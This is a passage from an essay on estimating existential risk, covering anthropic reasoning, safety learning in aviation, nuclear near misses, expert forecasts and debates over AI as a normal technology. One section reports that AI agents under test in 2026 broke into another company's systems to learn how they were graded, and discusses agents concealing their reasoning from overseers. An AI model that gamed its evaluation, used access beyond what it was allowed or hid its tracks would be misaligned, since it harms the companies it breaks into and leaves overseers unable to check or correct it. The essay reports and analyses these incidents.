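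Thomas thinks the bias cancels out. To see why, suppose there are also 1,000 safer planets, where the chance of an eruption is only 10 percent. People on either kind of planet have a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption.

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption with survivors | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption without survivors | 450 | 90 |

If people find no eruption in their past, the chance that they live on a dangerous planet is 500 out of 1,400, or 36 percent. An astronomer on Mars, who would have survived a fatal eruption on Earth, would reach the same figure after seeing no eruption. The figures match because two effects cancel. Survivors on dangerous planets find fewer eruptions in their past than the true risk would predict, but dangerous planets are also less likely to have survivors.

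Thomas thinks Snyder-Beattie and colleagues overlooked this second effect. They took it for granted that humans had become able to study their past, but reaching that point is itself evidence of a low risk. If developing that ability takes 200,000 years, humanity must have survived that long, which would be unlikely if the yearly risk were high.

The disagreement is about whether our own existence counts as evidence. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a game of Russian roulette with two guns that look the same. One fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. A player who plans to keep the same gun for a second round has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. The choice wouldn't matter if surviving the first round gave no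 evidence about which gun the player had picked.

The case is harder if either all planets are dangerous or all are safer, and there are so many that somebody survives either way. Crisford finds that the anthropic shadow can then return, but only if people reason as though they were chosen at random from observers at the same point in their planets' histories. That group is arbitrary and hard to define outside a simple model.

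Other ways of reasoning produce a much smaller effect. In the discussion of Rose's post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Lukas Finnveden considered two planets that are either both dangerous or both safer, with the same odds as in the table. Under one standard approach, the chance that the planets are dangerous is 38.5 percent instead of 36. Thomas also relies on a disputed principle about when to match one's beliefs to known probabilities. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) defends that principle.

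Thomas's argument seems stronger than the case for a large correction, mainly because survivors and the outside astronomer have the same relevant evidence. Turchin (2022) accepts the shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon* but estimates that it shortens Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100 in most plausible cases. Even a hundredfold error would raise the bound based on the survival of the genus *Homo* to about 1 in 8,700 a year, or roughly 1 percent per century.

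The dispute matters less for nuclear war because people would probably survive to record one. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. But even if it would, surviving the Cold War is evidence about how dangerous it was. Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the Cold War had a 99 percent chance of ending in extinction or that it had a 10 percent chance. Survival reduces the probability of the 99 percent hypothesis from 50 to 1.1 percent. If that hypothesis had instead put the chance of extinction at 50 percent, its probability would fall only to 36 percent. Survival is therefore much weaker evidence against a serious danger than against near-certain disaster.

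### Risks outside the bound

The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. It therefore excludes nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI, which earlier humans never faced. It also excludes any increase in natural risks due to modern conditions. For example, air travel can now spread a new disease around the world, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

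The bound can still show how large such an increase would have to be. If natural disease now had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the loosest bound allows, or 870 times as dangerous as the tightest allows. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the estimate ignores how old hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Early foragers did not depend on power grids or imported food, so their survival is poor evidence that a society dependent on both could withstand the same eruption, even if some people would live through it.

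Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-caused extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but say that this conclusion relies far more on speculation. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. Using the lower estimate, if one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been 1 in 3,000, over four times their loosest natural bound. If only one in a million did, the risk would have been 1 in 3 million, below their tightest bound.

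A large nuclear war has never happened, so researchers have to estimate its effects from models of smoke, climate and harvests. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one estimate that over 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, while another team predicts much less soot and milder effects. A record of survival can't show which estimate is closer, because it includes no such war.

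## Whether past success in making technology safe carries over

People who expect new technologies to stay manageable often point out how much safer earlier ones became. Their argument has four premises:

1. Powerful new technologies have often caused fatal accidents.
2. People investigated the accidents and changed designs, rules and habits.
3. Death rates then fell a long way.
4. Future technologies will resemble past ones in the ways that made this learning possible.

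The argument is that past technologies caused accidents, people responded and death rates fell, and that future technologies will resemble past ones. If all of this is true, we should expect nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI to become safer too. Historians can check the claims about the past. Most of the dispute is about the prediction that future technologies will resemble past ones.

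### Deaths from natural disasters

Deaths from earthquakes and cyclones show how well societies learn to protect themselves, even though technology doesn't cause these disasters. The table combines early figures from Gresser's *Natural disaster death rates fell by over 90% in the last century* (2023) with a recent average from EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026). All the figures come from the EM-DAT disaster database at the University of Louvain.

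| Period | Deaths per year | World population | Deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 524,000 | 2 billion | 26 |
| 1970s | 99,000 | 4 billion | 2.5 |
| 2005–2024 | 57,000 | About 7.3 billion | 0.8 |

The risk of dying in a disaster fell by a factor of about 30. Our World in Data's *A century of global deaths from disasters* (2022) credits better food security, stronger defences and faster relief, and says the fall does not mean disasters have become rarer or weaker. In the 20th century, droughts and floods often led to famines that killed millions of people in a year. Disasters now kill between 10,000 and 20,000 people in most years.

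Shorter trends are much less reliable, because a few disasters cause most of the deaths. AFP's *Climate change fuels disasters, but deaths don't add up* (2026) reports that storms killed 36,652 people between 2015 and 2025, compared with 184,237 in the decade before. One cyclone, which killed 138,366 people in Myanmar in 2008, accounts for over nine-tenths of that fall.

The database also misses most deaths from heat. The Lancet Countdown, a climate and health monitoring programme, estimates that heat killed 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021, according to AFP. That is more than nine times EM-DAT's recent annual average for deaths from all disasters. Heat deaths were also 63 percent higher than in the 1990s, while the world's population grew by about a third, so the risk per person rose by roughly a quarter. Societies have learned to protect people from famine and floods much better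 than from heat.

### Airline safety

Aviation is a closer test of the argument, because the technology itself became safer. Barnett (2019), in *Is It Safe?*, measures the risk of death per flight instead of per kilometre, because a flight's length has almost no effect on its risk. He weights each crash by the share of passengers killed. If ten million flights include one crash that kills all its passengers and another that kills a quarter, the risk is 1.25 in ten million, or 1 in 8 million.

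For the whole world, Barnett and his colleagues counted how many times passengers boarded a plane for each passenger death. MIT News' *Flying keeps getting safer* and an earlier MIT News report give these results:

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
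| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying fell in each successive period, and by a factor of 39 over about half a century. Several features of aviation made this possible. Passengers board planes billions of times a year, so even small changes in risk eventually show up in the figures. A crash rarely kills more than a few hundred people. Investigators can usually find the cause, and airlines can then fix the same fault on every similar aircraft.

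Regulation helped as well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that early aviation, like steamboats, mining and meatpacking, went through a race in which companies neglected safety because other people bore the cost. These races ended when regulators made the companies bear it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that social media companies have arguably neglected safety too, but regulators have been slow to act, partly because it is very hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. So societies don't automatically learn to make technology safe, and aviation may be an unusually favourable case.

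### Failed predictions of doom

Optimists also point out that many predictions of catastrophe have failed. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever governments did. Famines in that decade killed far fewer people than he predicted.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that natural resources would become cheaper over the next ten years. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. By 1990 all five cost less after inflation, and Ehrlich paid. Many people have treated the result as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem.

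In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) calculated who would have won Ehrlich's bet with Simon in every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61 percent of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5 percent. The 1980s, when the actual bet took place, were one of his 15 worst periods. He would also have won 59 percent of bets lasting 25 years.

These periods overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades, and the last few end during the commodity boom of the 2000s. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite looked only at calendar decades and found that Simon would have won five of ten by large margins, as well as a single bet over the whole century. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* describes a 2024 analysis by Hannah Ritchie in which each man again wins some decades. The outcome depends so much on the starting year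 that the bet is poor evidence for either side.

Metal prices are also a poor measure of human welfare. Simon and Ehrlich discussed a second bet but never agreed on its terms. *Truth Serum*, a post about that proposal, quotes an assessment showing that, of the measures Simon preferred, only skin cancer rates got worse. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004, and food supply per person increased. Those trends are much better evidence against Ehrlich's pessimism than metal prices are.

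Failed forecasts of extinction are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than failed forecasts of famine. Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction, so every such forecast we can check has failed, however good the forecasters were. People can check a forecast of famine whether or not it comes true.

As with the Cold War, survival is only weak evidence against such warnings unless the people who gave them said disaster was almost certain. Suppose ten people each warn of a different danger with a 10 percent chance of ending humanity. Even if all ten are right about the odds, humanity has about a 35 percent chance of surviving every one.

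Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts at least one wave of alarm about AI a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. In 2026 a researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Human survival to 2030 wouldn't show that there was no danger, though the warning may then look like another failed prophecy.

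### Pinker on existential risk

Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now*, argues against giving existential risks a high priority. He thinks people can imagine endless ways for humanity to end but cannot reliably estimate the small probability of each. Money and attention spent on far-fetched disasters cannot go to likelier ones. He also thinks false alarms do harm. Exaggerated American fears of Soviet missiles fed the nuclear arms race, and people who believe humanity is doomed may stop trying to solve its problems.

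On AI, Pinker argues that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, and that engineers test machines before trusting them with anything important. He takes nuclear war much more seriously and supports practical steps to make it less likely.

He is right that attention is limited and that false alarms do harm, but a probability that is hard to estimate is not necessarily small. His expectation that engineers will test dangerous machines properly also assumes that AI companies will behave as the aviation industry eventually did.

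### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor defend a similar view in more detail in "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have very large effects, but over decades. They argue that harm comes mainly when organisations put AI to use, and that organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less important ones. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, people would shut it down and redesign it long before any such system gained real power.

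In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against people's intentions and does enormous harm, a "speculative" risk, meaning one that may turn out to be zero once researchers know more. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements effectively ruled out an impact. They had good reason to keep watching the asteroid in the meantime. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't tell us how worried to be while a risk is still uncertain.

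*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that controlling AI without first aligning it with human intentions "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Its authors became less confident about safety as the evidence changed. Two months later they signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with writers who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it within ten years.

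Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They still think control can keep up with more capable AI if companies and governments invest enough in it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

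Critics doubt that AI belongs with earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. They reply that many of those limits, such as the time organisations need to change, lie outside the AI system, so a better design would not remove them. *AI is not normal technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI is like past technologies.

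Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but a weaker reason to expect safety. A company can lose control of a system it is still testing, and an attacker can use a system before hospitals or banks adopt it.

### When an accident is too big to learn from

Learning from accidents requires people to survive them and recover. Suppose each accident with a new technology teaches engineers enough to halve the risk. Five accidents would then reduce it 32-fold, almost as much as the risk in aviation has fallen since the 1970s. But if each accident had a one in five chance of destroying civilisation, civilisation would have only a 33 percent chance of surviving all five, however much engineers learned from each one.

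In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what is inside. Most inventions so far have been helpful or mixed. He hypothesises that if people keep inventing, they will eventually discover something that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments police individuals and cooperate with one another far more effectively than they do now.

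He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. If only one person in ten million wanted to use one, a world of eight billion people would have 800 potential attackers. In reality, a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. This difficulty is a lucky fact of physics that nobody could have known before scientists understood how nuclear weapons work.

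Bostrom claims only that nobody can be confident the hypothesis is false, not that he has shown it to be true. Much depends on whether a discovery helps attackers more than defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), using the example of computer security. Computer worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Defenders responded with better software, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. The essay accepts that this transition was painful.

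This example shows successful learning, but from attacks that were survivable. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They conclude that governments cannot keep powerful AI out of most people's hands for long and should strengthen society's defences instead. But the lack of a physical bottleneck also makes Bostrom's worry more serious, because scarce materials have done much to protect the world from nuclear attacks by small groups.

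### Two nuclear near misses

People can sometimes learn from near-disasters. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps needed to explode before a low-voltage safety switch stopped the process. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, concluded in 1969 that this switch alone had prevented a major catastrophe, and that a short circuit as the plane broke up could plausibly have bypassed it.

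The safeguard switch worked, but it was also lucky that no stray current reached the wrong wire. The United States has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the survival formula, a risk of about 7 percent per accident would still have left a one in ten chance of no explosion in all 32. The government did learn from such accidents. In 1968 it set a standard that a weapon in an accident should have no more than a one in a million chance of a nuclear explosion.

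In September 1983 a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

Separate radar was one safeguard, and senior leaders would have had to approve any retaliation. But Petrov later said he had been only about 50 percent sure that the alarm was false, and another officer might have reported it as a real attack. Secrecy also limits what people learn from near misses. The public did not hear about Petrov until the 1990s, and Jones's report stayed secret until 2013.

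### AI models in real computer systems

In 2026, AI models being tested entered real computer systems they were not supposed to reach. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) gained access to the internet, then broke into another company's systems to find out how their test was being graded.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support their view that problems with AI appear gradually. The behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The fierce public reaction puts pressure on companies to improve, which is how optimists expect learning to work.

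But the companies did not prevent the break-ins, and Kapoor and Narayanan say known methods would have stopped the best-known one. Many cybersecurity specialists blame a lack of basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers see a deeper problem with the models themselves and expect it to get worse as agents learn to conceal their reasoning.

Companies in early aviation also neglected safety until regulators intervened, so an industry that starts carelessly can still become safe. But an airliner crash is almost impossible to overlook, whereas an agent that hides its tracks may leave nothing to investigate. The known cases may therefore make agents look worse at concealment than they are. Lessons from AI incidents may also become outdated faster, because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves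 think that more capable agents will need better methods of control.

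## Whether this century is more dangerous than earlier ones

Past experience cannot settle how dangerous nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI are, so some researchers estimate the danger by judgement. The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity entered a uniquely dangerous period with the first atomic test in 1945. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, counting both extinction and anything equally permanent, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

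| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human causes | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that the philosopher based his estimate of the risk from natural causes on humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries. That record alone does not support a risk as low as 1 in 10,000 per century, which fits better with how long related species survived.

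Ord explains his figure for AI in an interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020). He gave about a 50 percent chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20 percent chance that they would lose control of the future if they did. Multiplying the two gives 10 percent. Someone who now puts the first chance at 95 percent and keeps the second at 20 percent would get 19 percent.

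In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explained why he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. The worst emissions scenario now looked very unlikely, and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expected from a given amount of carbon. But Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45 percent of the money for work on nuclear peace had pulled out.

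He found no clear trend in the risks from pandemics and AI. Researchers developed Covid-19 vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, but he thinks the problem of making them care about those values remains. He also worried about the race between the largest technology companies. He gave no new estimates because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much.

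### Judgements, not frequencies

Ord's figure of 1 in 6 describes how strongly he expects a catastrophe, given what he knows. He did not calculate it from past cases, as an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, so another well-informed person could reasonably give a much lower figure.

Waiting will not settle the matter either, because humanity has an 83 percent chance of getting through the century even if Ord is right.

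Ord tells readers not to treat his existential risk estimates as precise or completely objective. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his explanation that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude", but warns that people may anchor on his figures anyway.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) criticizes an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. She objects that no data support the figure and that a percentage makes a wild claim seem scientific. She is right that the number adds no evidence. But a government deciding how much to spend on prevention has to judge whether the danger is nearer to 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, and a stated number at least lets others see that judgement and dispute it.

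### What groups of forecasters think

One person's guess may be eccentric, so researchers have also asked groups. The largest forecasting tournament on existential risk ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were specialists in particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results.

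The institute put similar questions to a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026, and to four leading AI models in September. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports both sets of answers. The table shows median forecasts for disasters from any cause.

| | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 2022 | 20% | 6% |
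| Superforecasters, 2022 | 9% | 1% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 10% | – |
| AI models, 2026 | 19% | – |

Even the superforecasters' estimate of 1 percent is more than a hundred times Ord's estimate of natural risk over the same period, and about ten times the loosest upper bound on natural extinction risk inferred from how long humans have survived. So the typical forecaster in each group of the 2022 tournament thought this century far more dangerous to the species than an average one, although the groups disagreed about how much.

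They also disagreed about which dangers are worst. According to a comparison in the comments on the institute's announcement, superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord thinks an engineered pathogen is 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI.

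Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion, despite prizes for persuading others. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody is likely to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may come from a general tendency to see the world as fragile or robust.

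The specialists were not a random sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. About half of the specialists also dropped out.

The wording of the question may be a more serious problem. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the specialists already had views and superforecasters should be more used to reasoning with probabilities. But if the wording made the superforecasters' estimate even a hundred times too high, the corrected estimate would be no higher than Ord's figure for natural risks.

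Other surveys are hard to compare with these. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* summarises a large survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at about 5 percent. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The institute's panel put the chance of an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at only 0.3 percent, so the MIT experts presumably had much smaller catastrophes in mind.

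### When forecasters underestimate AI

Some predictions from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred, while specialists gave 24.6 percent. For AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent.

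Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI models would score 32 percent on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

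Ord separates the question of how likely very capable AI is from the question of how likely disaster is if people build it. Todd's finding bears on the first. The institute's 2026 panel answered something close to the second, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results. The median expert sees a 2 percent chance of an AI disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if progress is rapid.

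Suppose a forecaster accepts both numbers and initially gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance. Her overall estimate is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 percent. If recent events persuade her that rapid progress has a 75 percent chance, her estimate rises to 8 percent. A superforecaster who underestimated AI progress should therefore probably raise a low estimate of risk, but even double that estimate would be far below those of the most worried specialists.

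We can infer little from the error about whether capable AI would be disastrous. Some people could even lower their estimate of that risk, because AI advanced faster than they expected without causing a catastrophe, though a few such years are weak evidence. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the specialists, partly because the specialists had been even more overoptimistic about green technology. People's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought the century was.

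### The time of perils

At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. Ord therefore expects the dangerous period to last a few centuries at most, ending when people either learn to control the risks or succumb to them. He calls the safe state that could follow "existential security". The astronomer Carl Sagan had earlier written of civilisations passing through a "time of perils", and philosophers now use that name for the hypothesis that risk is high today and will later become very low.

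The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much depends on this hypothesis. Many people argue that a high risk makes reducing it enormously valuable, because humanity could have a very long future. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that a high risk also makes a long future unlikely. In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction r.

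1. People who survive this century gain its value and a chance of later ones. On average this is worth v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + …, which adds up to v / r.
2. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r.
3. The gain is therefore (f × r) × (v / r) = f × v.

The risk r cancels out, so cutting it by a tenth gains a tenth of one century's value whatever r is. If r is 1 in 6, the cut adds 1.67 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth six centuries. If r is 1 in 100, the cut adds only 0.1 points, but survival is worth a hundred centuries. The gain is large, since it includes the lives of people now alive, but it is not astronomical.

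The result changes if risk later falls. The table shows the gain, in centuries of value, from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 1 in 6 during the dangerous centuries.

| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Risk then falls to 1 in 100 | Risk then falls to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 167 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 116 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 5 |
| No end | 0.1 | 0.1 |

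The gain is enormous only if risk soon falls by a factor of a thousand or more and stays low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting that. Settlements on other planets would protect people from an asteroid, but perhaps not from a hostile AI, and people may not build self-sufficient ones for centuries. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that danger in Aschenbrenner's model depends on consumption, while the worst dangers on Ord's list come from new technology. He accepts that people may become wiser but sees little evidence that wisdom alone would make them a thousand times safer.

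Some people think AI itself could end the dangerous period. They see the arrival of machines more capable than people as a single transition. If it goes well, those machines could detect pathogens, prevent wars and keep other dangerous systems in check. This would explain a sudden and lasting fall in risk, but the hypothesis would then depend on a forecast about one technology.

A defender can also reply that the hypothesis only needs to be possible. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that risk falls to 1 in 10,000 after this century, and otherwise it never falls. The expected gain is then about 1.8 centuries of value, 18 times the gain under constant risk. The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of that gain depends on a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 percent, the extra gain is negligible.

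Thorstad's model also leaves out growth. If the value of centuries rises steadily (v, 2v, 3v and so on), the gain from reducing risk becomes f × v / r. Reducing risk is then worth more than in the simple model, but its value falls as the risk rises. Both versions show that living in a dangerous century does not necessarily let people secure a vast future, but neither is evidence that the risk is low.

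### Do we live at the most influential time?

In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill is sceptical of a related claim, that people can do more good with a given amount of effort now than at any other time. If humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, and each century is equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Raising that chance to 10 percent would require evidence about 1,100 times as likely to appear in the most influential century as in any other.

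MacAskill doubts that the evidence is that strong. People easily overrate the importance of their own time, and many in the past thought they lived at a turning point. He also notes that knowledge has grown since 1600, when someone who wanted to help the distant future would hardly have known what to do. People in 2300 may think the same of us. If so, it could be better to save money and build up knowledge for them.

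Ord and others have answered that we should not start by assuming every century is equally likely to be decisive. They argue that earlier centuries are more likely to be, because an early decision can affect everything that follows and humanity can go extinct only once.

Another answer is that we already know the present is unusual. Karnofsky calculated that if the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, there would have to be several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Growth near the present rate therefore can't last long. If only ten of the 10,000 centuries can have such growth, and the most influential century must be one of those ten, the chance that this century is the most influential rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

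The disagreement is about that last assumption. Fast growth brings dangerous inventions, but events in a slower century might determine which values or institutions last. The low starting probability is a good reason to distrust confident claims that this century is the most influential. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that this century is dangerous, because ten or twenty centuries could be dangerous but only one can be the most influential.

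### Hanson's dream time

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks the present is a brief exception, but for a different reason. In *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), he argues that our distant descendants will probably live near subsistence, as most of our ancestors did. Output has outpaced population for about two centuries, which has let people escape the Malthusian economy, but physical limits will eventually slow the growth of wealth, and population can always catch up. Until then, people are rich enough to hold false beliefs and follow habits that would have ruined their ancestors.

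People in rich countries now have few children, the opposite of what Malthus's model predicts. Hanson replies that groups who have more children will eventually outnumber the rest. A group that starts at 1 percent of the population and grows by 2 percent a year becomes the majority in about 230 years if everyone else's numbers stay the same. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes a faster route, in which companies copy simulated human minds so cheaply that wages fall to the cost of running one more copy.

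The argument about birth rates requires children to keep their parents' habits for many generations, but many children of large families go on to have small families. It also requires that nobody succeeds in limiting population growth or the copying of minds. Hanson's view is more convincing as a warning that prosperity needs continued protection than as a forecast. If he is right, though, humanity could survive every danger on Ord's list and still lose much of what makes present lives better than past ones.

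### Safest for a person, most dangerous for the species

Karnofsky suggests that everyday violence has fallen while the risk of rare, enormous catastrophes has grown. Both can be true because a person's risk of dying is different from the species' risk of extinction. A population can lose 3.4 percent of its people each year and survive because births replace them. A 0.18 percent yearly chance that everyone dies at once causes far fewer deaths on average, but it adds up to a 1 in 6 chance of extinction per century.

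Adding that risk to present death rates barely changes the comparison for an individual. Suppose that Ord is right, that every existential catastrophe kills everyone, and that the risk never falls. A newborn's chance of dying before age five would then rise from about 4 percent to a little under 5 percent, compared with 43 percent in 1800. If people would otherwise live to 74, the average lifespan would fall to about 69 years, still more than twice the world average in 1820.

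The risk of extinction would have to be about 3 percent a year, or 95 percent per century, to bring the average life back down to the 29 years of 1820. At any lower risk, a newborn today can expect to live longer than one born then, even if this century is far more dangerous to humanity as a whole.
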